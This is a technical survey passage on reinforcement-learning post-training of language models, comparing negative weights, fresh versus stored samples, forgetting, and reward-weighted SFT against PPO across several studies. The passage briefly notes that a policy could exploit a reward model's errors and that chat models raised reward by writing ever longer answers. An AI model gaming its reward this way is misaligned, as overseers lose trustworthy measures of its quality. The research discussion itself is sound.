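GRPO's loss is $-A\rho$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the probability ratio between the new and old policies, so its derivative with respect to $\rho$ is $-A$. If a fraction $p$ of the sampled answers are right, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. The two losses therefore have the same gradients. Multiplying by $1 - p$ instead gives GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

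The extra factor simplifies the proof, but it also changes which questions get the most weight. Without it, the gap between the weights of right and wrong answers is $1/(1-p)$, so training maximizes $-\log(1-p)$ and gives the most weight to questions the model nearly always solves. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues got worse results with no factor than with either of the other two options.

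NFT and GRPO differ when training takes several steps per batch. GRPO stops pushing down a token from a wrong answer once its ratio falls to 0.8, while NFT reduces the push gradually. At a solve rate of one half, NFT's weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability is two-thirds of its initial value at a ratio of 0.8, and a third at 0.5. If the token becomes more likely instead, the logarithm in NFT's loss can grow without bound, so Chen and colleagues put a floor under its argument. A very low floor penalizes such tokens heavily and made the results worse. The floor they chose keeps the penalty from rising above its initial level.

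In practice, NFT applies the loss to each token's ratio but uses one solve rate for the whole question. An exact token-level version would need the chance of success from each partial answer, which PPO's value network is trained to estimate.

The equivalence is good evidence that the distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning depends partly on how a method is derived. It does not show that training can work without negative weights, because NFT's gradient has them. NFT also still needs fresh samples and a verifier.

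### What right answers achieve alone

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics questions. In each of 320 rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions and was updated 16 times. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per round, drawn from a set of about 860,000 problems. RAFT++, their version of rejection sampling, adds PPO's importance ratio and clipping.

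Both teams report average accuracy, over six mathematics benchmarks for Chen and colleagues and three for Xiong and colleagues. The last column gives the gain from right answers alone as a share of the gain from using both kinds:

| Study and model | Before | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 (GRPO) | 99% |
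| Xiong and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 (GRPO) | 95% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 49.5 (GRPO) | 93% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 (NFT) | 83% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 (NFT) | 78% |

NFT also did about as well as DAPO, which scored 51.2 on the smaller model and 59.9 on the larger. Training on right answers alone therefore produces most of the improvement in every case, and the remainder is largest for the 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already memorize well, which leaves learning from mistakes as the bottleneck. However, their comparison may overstate the value of wrong answers, because NFT gave hard questions more weight while their rejection sampling weighted all questions equally. They found that giving hard questions more weight improves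 results by itself.

Other details can matter more than negative weights. In Xiong and colleagues' Qwen experiments, rejection sampling without the ratio and clipping scored 52.3. Adding both raised the score by 3.8 points, while RAFT++ and GRPO differed by only 0.2. Negative weights can also hurt performance. On LLaMA, plain REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones scored 24.2, below the 25.9 of the simplest rejection sampling.

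To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of prompts from REINFORCE. Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong helped most, while removing those whose answers were all correct did little. The baseline identity suggests a reason. If every answer to a prompt scores −1, the average update is zero, so the update from any one batch is noise that moves probability from some wrong answers to others. GRPO avoids this because it gives every answer to such a prompt an advantage of zero.

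Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO owes its success mainly to this filtering, but one of their results does not fit that conclusion. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives zero weight to prompts with only wrong answers, yet doing this alone did not improve the reward. The variants may have differed in effective step size, since prompts with zero weight still count in the batch average, unlike removed prompts.

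RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of the RAFT++ policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, had dropped sharply. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, kept the LLaMA model's entropy higher and improved its later training, so negative weights are evidently not the only remedy for this problem.

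### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues did the opposite and discarded the *right* answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight answers per prompt, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy, while a large $k$ measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
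|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model gained 12.5 points on MATH without any reinforcement of right answers, nearly as much as with PPO. Training on right answers alone lowered its score at 256 attempts by 5.7 points, so it could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model could solve with enough tries. The AIME figures at 256 attempts are much less reliable, because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

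Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient for a single token. Raising a right token lowers every alternative, including other right ones, whereas lowering a wrong token raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. This is true of each update, but the two formulas differ only in sign, and their averages over fresh samples are equal. The random walk among right answers, which continues on prompts the model has already solved, seems to explain more of the difference. It fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements, in which entropy fell quickly when training used only right answers and hardly changed when it used only wrong ones.

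The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. Reducing the weight of right answers to 0.1 changes the size of the average step and reduces the noise among right answers, but REINFORCE still maximizes the same function of the solve rate.

The contrast was starker in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the model in thinking mode. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement. Presumably the model could already reason in the better way but rarely did, and reinforcing its usual successful answers made it do so even less often.

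Both models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and this method should work best on such models. A negative weight carries no information about the right answer. It moves probability to the alternatives the model already favours, and if those are bad too, the model needs to be trained on a good answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighting for models with strong prior knowledge.

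### Wrong steps in place of wrong answers

The methods so far give a whole answer one weight, although both right and wrong answers can mix good steps with bad ones. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, using two older models, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. They trained these models on new problems and solutions that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in the style of GSM8K and MATH.

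After SFT on the larger models' solutions, further training on the smaller model's own correct answers improved accuracy as much as doubling the number of problems. But training on too many self-generated answers to the same problems could make the model worse, because some reached the right result through irrelevant or mistaken steps, and SFT reinforced those steps too. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately added such steps to correct answers, a model trained on the altered answers did worse than the model that had written the originals.

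Adding wrong answers didn't help at first. DPO on pairs of whole right and wrong answers failed to improve on SFT. Setlur and colleagues then looked for the step at which each wrong answer failed. From every partial solution they had the model write several continuations, and they used the fraction that succeeded to estimate the value $Q$ of the solution so far. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it makes:

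$$A_i = Q(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i) - Q(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i - 1)$$

If a solution has a 60% chance of success before a step and 10% after it, the step has an advantage of −0.5, however good the earlier steps were. In the version tested most, each wrong answer was cut off after the step with the lowest value, and DPO trained the model to prefer a right answer to the truncated one. The improvement was equivalent to having eight times as many problems. The method saves problems and teacher solutions, but estimating the values takes many additional rollouts.

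Setlur and colleagues also prove that DPO on suitably chosen pairs of steps has the same optimum as advantage-weighted regression with weights $\exp(A_i/\beta)$, which are all positive. A method can therefore learn from failures without giving them negative weight, if it uses them to estimate how each step changes the chance of success. This suggests that ignoring the information in failures hurts rejection sampling more than the lack of negative weights does.

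### Too much negative weight

Decugis and colleagues tested the balance directly, at larger scale and over much longer training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 programming problems. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and divided the weights of wrong answers by a constant $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ doubles those weights, and $\delta = 2$ halves them.

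Excess positive weight made entropy fall faster. Right programs resembled one another, so reinforcing them concentrated the policy on a few kinds of solution. (Decugis and colleagues also derive a formula for this effect, but it predicts *rising* entropy when positive weight dominates. The measurements are better evidence.)

Excess negative weight kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but the gains did not last. On the LiveCodeBench programming problems, the 7B model with doubled negative weight solved 35.7% with one attempt and 60.5% with 100, compared with 37.4% and 62.5% for balanced weights. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, which were unlike the training data, doubling the negative weight raised accuracy with one attempt from 37.9% to 43.1% but lowered the share solved within 100 attempts from 81.4% to 79.2%. Both AIME differences are close to the margin of error.

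To see what the models had learned, Decugis and colleagues compared their parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits, they measured how much of the change lay along a single direction:

| Model and weights | Share of all change that is in the output layer | Share of the output layer's change in one direction |
|---|---|---|
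| 7B, balanced | under 10% | 62% |
| 7B, wrong answers × 2 | 88.5% | 96% |
| 32B, balanced | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 32B, wrong answers × 1.25 | 4.0% | 45.6% |

Wrong programs fail in many unrelated ways, so the updates that make them less likely largely cancel out, except for what the programs have in common. In these runs, the remaining effect was to discourage tokens that do not belong in code, such as Chinese, Russian or Thai words. Avoiding these tokens helps at first but brings little further improvement. When Decugis and colleagues periodically reset the last four layers towards their original values, the 7B model with doubled negative weight lost most of its improvement, while the balanced model benefited.

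The effect is weaker at 32B, and the differences in accuracy are smaller. The milder imbalance in the 32B run may explain part of this, so the table does not isolate the effect of scale.

Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between entropy and pass@100 across their runs, so high entropy evidently does not mean a wide range of good solutions. A policy can have high entropy because it spreads probability over several right answers, or because training has only made wrong answers less likely.

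The paper's own method, FADE, changes the balance between positive and negative answers during training. It starts with equal total weight on each and extra weight on hard prompts, then increases the negative weight once entropy falls below a target. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model reached 40.7% with one attempt and 68.2% with 100. The best fixed weighting, which was also balanced and favoured hard prompts, reached 40.3% and 66.0%. Most of the gain over GRPO thus came from favouring hard prompts, and changing the balance during training mainly added variety.

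### What negative weights are worth

Bad answers become less likely even without negative weights, and a model trained only on its right answers usually gets most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. In the comparisons by Xiong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the best method with negative weights beat training on right answers alone by a fraction of a point to about seven points, with the largest gap at 32B. Qwen3-4B was an exception, since it did not improve when trained on right answers alone. Negative weights more clearly help the model keep more of its different ways of solving problems, which matters if it will make many attempts or continue training for a long time.

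The results on variety seem to conflict. Zhu and colleagues preserved it by training on wrong answers alone, while Decugis and colleagues lost some of it by doubling the weight on wrong answers. The tasks and models differed, but training length is a likely cause. The narrowing that Decugis and colleagues describe builds up over thousands of steps, and runs that weight wrong answers heavily look good early on.

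It is unclear whether emphasising positive or negative weights makes learning faster. Xiong and colleagues saw faster early learning with only positive weights, while Decugis and colleagues saw faster early learning with extra negative weight. In both cases the balanced method caught up. For long training, the safest default is roughly equal total positive and negative weight, with no weight on prompts where every answer fails. For a short run, or for training on stored answers with no limit on the downward push, leaving out the negative weights loses little and avoids the main risk.

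## Whether the samples must come from the current model

Having the model write new answers throughout training is slow. A developer could instead sample once and reuse the answers, or refresh them from time to time. Training is called online when the current model writes the answers and offline when they come from a fixed set. The theoretical argument for online training is that the model can find good answers missing from the fixed set and learn from its own mistakes. Developers have to find out by experiment how recent the samples must be.

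### The same loss on fixed and fresh answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares online and offline training with the same loss, IPO, changing only the source of the answers. IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the policy towards a set gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the data and judged the results. Offline training used the labelled pairs directly. In online training, the current policy wrote both answers, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labelled pairs, chose between them.

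The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because both online and offline training made the policy worse once it had moved too far from that model. Online training did better on all four datasets and reached higher peak performance, although the team had tuned only the offline version's settings. Online training also has to generate and score answers, so the two versions did not use equal computation.

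The team then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them keeps the same prompts, answers and labels, but the answers no longer come from the policy that is learning from them. On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. So with this loss, the variety of answers that online training produces does not explain its advantage. Limited shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly old answers work as well as new ones.

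The result changed when the team ran SFT on the better answer of each pair: shuffled data then did about as well as online training. This is probably because IPO can widen the gap between two answers by making both less likely. In these runs the preferred answers did become less likely, most of all offline. If the policy no longer writes either answer, the gap between them has little to do with what it does write. SFT trains the policy to copy a good answer, whatever it currently writes. But those good answers were available only because someone had already run online training.

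IPO also barely improved the SFT model when the final online policy had written both answers in each pair, even though those answers were good. It worked better when the SFT model had written at least one of the answers.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling from the current policy helps most when the starting model rarely gives the best answers. When it already gives them often, offline supervised methods can work well. Their online and offline methods learned from the same preferences but differed in loss as well as sampling. They also found that current-policy samples and negative weights each help, and that the benefits add up.

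With fresh samples, training can reach rare answers in stages. Suppose the best answers have two good features, each appearing independently in 5% of the starting model's answers. Both appear together in only 0.25%, so 100 samples have a 22% chance of including an answer with both. But about ten of the samples will have at least one of the features. If training on those raises each feature to 50%, about 25 of the next 100 samples will have both.

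### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 steps

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a team at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the copy of the model that generated answers was updated to the latest version. They used a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for general chat. AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate against a baseline model, corrected for answer length.

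| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 78.7 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

On NuminaMath, refreshing at every step gained 3.2 points over never refreshing, and refreshing every 100 steps kept 2.9 of them. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps kept 28.4 of the 29.9 points gained by refreshing at every step. Occasional refreshes preserved at least 90% of the benefit in these two comparisons. The Math500 scores are noisier and show no trend with refresh frequency.

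All the DPO runs used the same starting model, scorer and form of the loss. The team kept the reference model in the DPO loss fixed in some runs and updated it in others.

The chat result also doesn't separate the effect of fresher answers from the effect of less repetition. The team trained on 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, and each pass through the prompts took 32 steps. Offline training could therefore reuse the same stored answers up to 47 times, while refreshing every 10 steps supplied new answers on every pass. Some of the 28-point gain may come from training on more distinct answers rather than fresher ones.

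### Stale answers in large systems

Large systems now often run sampling and training at the same time, so the model may change several times between generating an answer and training on it. Engineers call such answers stale.

*DORA* (2026), which describes one such system, compares answers by age. Answers from the current model were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one update old. The gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes, and the stale answers had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for the others. The model was also improving by only about 0.11 percentage points per update, so an answer three updates old should be at most 0.34 points less likely to be right.

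This shows that slightly older models write answers that are about as good, but not that training on those answers works as well, because a correct answer can still have a distorted weight. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes the problem to large importance ratios, which make the updates noisier when each answer has a single ratio. As in importance-weighted SFT, small changes in the probabilities of many tokens multiply into a huge ratio for a long answer.

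According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), stale answers remain useful if the training method controls the resulting updates, for example by lowering the learning rate. Discarding the oldest answers is riskier because the longest answers tend to be the oldest, so a strict age limit would remove more of the hard problems and leave the model to train on easy ones.

### Rounds of sampling, filtering and SFT

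A developer who wants to keep the SFT loss can repeat rejection sampling, using the improved model to generate answers for each new round. This is known as expert iteration.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PPO on two sets of school-level word problems, using Llama 2 models. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best version of PPO in each case.

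| Task and starting point | Model size | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with SFT data | 7B | 48 | 46 |
| GSM8K, with SFT data | 13B | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, no SFT data | 7B | 31 | 32 |
| GSM8K, no SFT data | 13B | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, no SFT data | 7B | 58 | 44 |
| SVAMP, no SFT data | 13B | 69 | 52 |

With SFT data, expert iteration reached its best accuracy after only two rounds. But it differed from PPO in much more than the loss. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 answers per question and restarted SFT from the pretrained model. PPO sampled four answers per question, continued from the SFT model if there was one, and trained only a small set of added parameters. In the runs with SFT data, expert iteration used roughly ten times as many answers as PPO, but both methods took about a day because PPO needed more memory and ran more slowly.

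Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the methods performed so similarly because neither found much that the pretrained model could not already do. If so, the result may not hold for tasks where the model has to discover something new.

Xiong and colleagues compared PPO with rejection sampling more closely in 2025, drawing new samples in every round for both methods and tuning the settings for each. PPO scored 52.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.2 points above plain rejection sampling, and 26.9 with LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0 point above it. With both models, PPO scored below the version of rejection sampling that adds the importance ratio and clipping. These results suggest that SFT on freshly filtered answers can match PPO on problems with a verifier.

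Rejection sampling does less well when the rounds are few. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), three rounds of rejection sampling beat one round by 3.2 percentage points, while GRPO beat one round by 10.9, so the two extra rounds recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead. On problems unlike the training data, the extra rounds gained only 0.3 points.

The 30% figure is rough, because scores for the same model changed by up to 2.3 points when it ran on a different machine. GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times, learned from wrong answers, sampled more answers and used a higher learning rate, and any of these could account for the other 70% of its lead. In the Meta experiments, where the loss always included rejected answers, refreshing the samples every 100 steps kept nearly the whole benefit, so infrequent sampling may not be why the figure here is low.

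### Forgetting

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) measured this by training each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
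|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

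The SFT models were trained on correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter model. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A KL penalty explains little of this difference, because GRPO without the penalty caused about as little forgetting in every case except Llama on IFEval.

### Why fresh samples keep the model close to where it started

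Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that a model forgets more when training moves it further from its starting point, and that training on its own samples moves it less. Many policies can solve a task, and updates on the model's own samples favour the ones close to the current policy.

The argument starts from rejection sampling. Let $p$ be the current policy, and let $P$ be the total probability it gives to right answers. Keeping only its right answers produces the distribution $q_{\text{RS}}(y) = p(y)/P$. For any policy $q$ that gives only right answers,

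$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \log \frac{1}{P} + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{RS}})$$

The first term is the same for all such policies, and the second is zero only for $q_{\text{RS}}$. So the closest perfect policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this by proving that policy gradients converge to the closest perfect policy, but their proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true for neural networks.

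Ordinary gradient steps do not quite keep the proportions. Take the earlier example of two right answers at 0.3 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong one. Training until about 99% of answers are right gives:

| Method | First right answer | Second right answer | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible policy | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Policy gradient, small steps | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
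| SFT, demonstrations of the first | 0.99 | under 0.01 | 1.1 |
| SFT, demonstrations of the second | under 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.2 |

The policy gradient stays close to the minimum, while SFT can end up much further from it, depending on which of the right answers the demonstrations contain.

To test whether distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits. Any label with the same parity as the digit shown counted as correct, so each image had several correct labels. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and reinforcement learning. When they chose the correct labels closest to the network's own predictions, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

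For language models the evidence is weaker. The same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation in their experiments, and Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in theirs. The proof also concerns $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, but the best predictor in the measurements was $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. The latter is infinite for any policy that assigns zero probability to a wrong answer the starting model sometimes gave.

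Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on the reverse KL that reinforcement learning minimizes. They simulated a policy with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Minimizing reverse KL moved the new-task peak and left the old one largely unchanged, while minimizing forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, took probability from the old peak. With a single-peaked policy, however, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than reverse KL. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

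### Fresh samples or negative weights?

GRPO differs from SFT in its negative weights as well as its samples, and some researchers had credited the negative weights with preventing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions in four ways:

| | Current model's answers | Stored answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No negative weights | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | SFT: more forgetting |
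| Negative weights | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO is a loss on pairs of answers, similar to DPO but without a reference model. The two methods that used the current model's answers also stayed closer to the starting model at the same accuracy. Negative weights made little difference. REINFORCE with these rewards is SFT on the model's latest right answers, so the SFT loss does not by itself cause forgetting.

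This result comes from one task, and SimPO differs from GRPO in more than its samples. The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, since their rewards were also 1 and 0.

The four-way test does not show whether the answers must come from the *current* model or can come from an earlier version of it. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written before training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this caused less forgetting than SFT on the larger model's answers when the training task was IFEval, but more when it was MMLU. With this method, training on MMLU lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 34.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 under GRPO.

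The closeness argument doesn't easily explain this result. Right answers from the starting model are samples from $q_{\text{RS}}$, the closest perfect policy, so the model forgot even though its target was ideal. Repetition is a likely cause. On a prompt the model always solves, the updates from fresh right answers average to zero, but stored answers keep pulling the model towards their exact wording. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the trained task.

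Generating new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this on two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, training until accuracy on the trained task matched SFT's. The models forgot at most slightly more than under GRPO. The first pass uses the same kind of data as SFT on the starting model's answers, so the forgetting in that form of SFT probably comes from reusing those answers in later passes.

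Samples that don't come from the current model also work fairly well. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run, the model gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than it did under GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

### When reinforcement learning restores skills and when it erodes them

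In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning mainly as a repair for damage done by SFT. They trained two models on a card game in which the player must reach 24 by arithmetic, with face cards worth 10, and then tested them with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B scored 17.5% on the changed game early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after PPO. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then recovered to 19.7%. When SFT had gone on too long, PPO could not undo the damage.

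A preference for policies close to the starting point does not explain this recovery, because PPO started from the damaged SFT model and such a preference should have preserved the damage. Perhaps the reward strengthened general arithmetic skills that SFT had weakened but not removed, which would also explain why recovery failed after very long SFT. The evidence is limited because it comes from one game and an unfinished draft, with no run of PPO alone to compare against. Jin and colleagues tested a variant of the trained task, whereas the other two teams tested unrelated skills.

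Training on fresh samples can still weaken other skills. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, online DPO on chat prompts, with new answers sampled at every step, lowered the Llama model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model first trained on mathematics fell from 58.7 to 33.3 after the same kind of chat training.

The type of reward may explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so the policy stops changing once it always answers correctly. A reward model's score can nearly always go a little higher, and the Meta team's chat models raised it by writing longer and longer answers. In RLHF, fresh samples alone may therefore do little to prevent forgetting, and the KL penalty or mixed training data may be needed more. When the Meta team trained on mathematics and chat together, the model scored 57.3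 on Math500 and still improved at chat.

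## How reward-weighted training compares with PPO on human preferences

In theory, SFT with exponential reward weights leads to the same policy as PPO with a KL penalty, so a developer could keep the reward model and drop PPO. Experiments on human preferences only partly support this. Among weighted methods trained on newly sampled answers, one was unstable and another beat PPO, although the PPO runs were weak. Weighted SFT on stored answers takes far less compute, but human judges rated it well below PPO in one comparison.

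### AWR, APA and PPO

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, compared PPO with AWR and with their own method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA). AWR and APA both start from the target $\pi_{\text{init}} \exp(A/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model after SFT. AWR fits the target by weighted SFT, while APA minimizes a squared error between log-probabilities:

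$$L_{\text{APA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} \right)^2 \right]$$

Differentiating this loss shows that each update is an SFT step on the sampled token with weight

$$2\left[ \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)} \right]$$

At the start the logarithm is zero, so the weight is proportional to the advantage and can be negative, as in PPO's first step. Later the logarithm acts as a KL penalty, and the update stops changing a token's probability once it reaches its target. APA's results are therefore not evidence for weighted SFT with positive weights.

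Zhu and colleagues used an AWR loss with no term to keep the policy close to the SFT model, and they point out that such training may not converge.

The experiments used Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with three random seeds per method. The policy generated 64 replies at a time, and each batch was used for two training passes that updated only the last two layers.

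APA reached the highest reward at all three model sizes. AWR's loss exploded at $\beta = 0.1$, the temperature Zhu and colleagues used for APA, so they raised it to 1 for AWR. The formulas suggest the loss exploded because, at $\beta = 0.1$, a token with advantage 1 gets an initial weight of 20 under APA but $e^{10}$, about 22,000, under AWR. Peng and colleagues had capped AWR's weights to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues mention no cap. When they trained Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, AWR's reward fell immediately and PPO brought no improvement. They ran PPO with a software library's default settings, so better tuning might have helped it.

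AWR did better on fixed data. Zhu and colleagues had the reward model score all the replies in the dataset, then trained the two smaller models on them with one seed. AWR beat APA and ILQL, an older method for learning from stored text, but no method improved much on SFT. They suggest the stored replies differed too much from what the policy wrote by then.

The same reward model supplied the training reward and scored all these results, so a policy that exploited the model's errors would look like a success. The abstract calls the evaluator a separate reward model, but it is separate only from the policy. Without a KL penalty, PPO on the smallest model reached a higher reward than APA while moving much further from the SFT model, and the experiment cannot show whether PPO's replies were any better.

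### Reward weighting on stored answers, judged by people

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, had people rank the answers. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter model by SFT and then continued in four ways. Three used about 100,000 stored answers with scores from a reward model: RWR, filtering (SFT on the answers with above-average scores), and conditioning, which puts the score into the prompt. PPO used only the prompts and wrote its own answers. GPT-4 also rated the results, on a scale from 1 to 10:

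| Training | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning on the score | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

People ranked conditioning and PPO about equal, followed by filtering, SFT and RWR. Both judges ranked RWR last, below the SFT model it started from.

The temperature probably explains part of this. Hu and colleagues standardized the scores, most of which then lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and set $\beta = 5$. An answer at 2.5 gets a weight of 1.65 and one at −2.5 gets 0.61, so the bad answer counts 37% as much as the good one. At $\beta = 1$, the good answer would have had 148 times the weight of the bad one. Part of the data came from the reward model's training set, which includes answers people had rejected, and RWR trained the model to imitate those too.

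A lower temperature might not have been enough, because filtering removed the below-average answers completely and still did no better than SFT in GPT-4's ratings. The style of the data may be another cause, since some of it came from academic collections with very short answers. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should take priority, the RWR model replied "Technological progress", while the PPO model gave a numbered list of considerations. PPO could develop a fuller style that the reward model scored highly, whether or not the answers in the data were written that way.

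Human raters ranked responses to 160 prompts only on richness, clarity and friendliness, not on whether the answers were true. This favours long, confident answers, which may have helped both PPO and conditioning.

### Conditioning on a score

Conditioning gives every training answer weight 1 but labels it with its score. The model learns what good and bad answers look like, and users ask for a good one by putting a high score in the prompt. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used the simplest version, with one special token for "good" and another for "bad".

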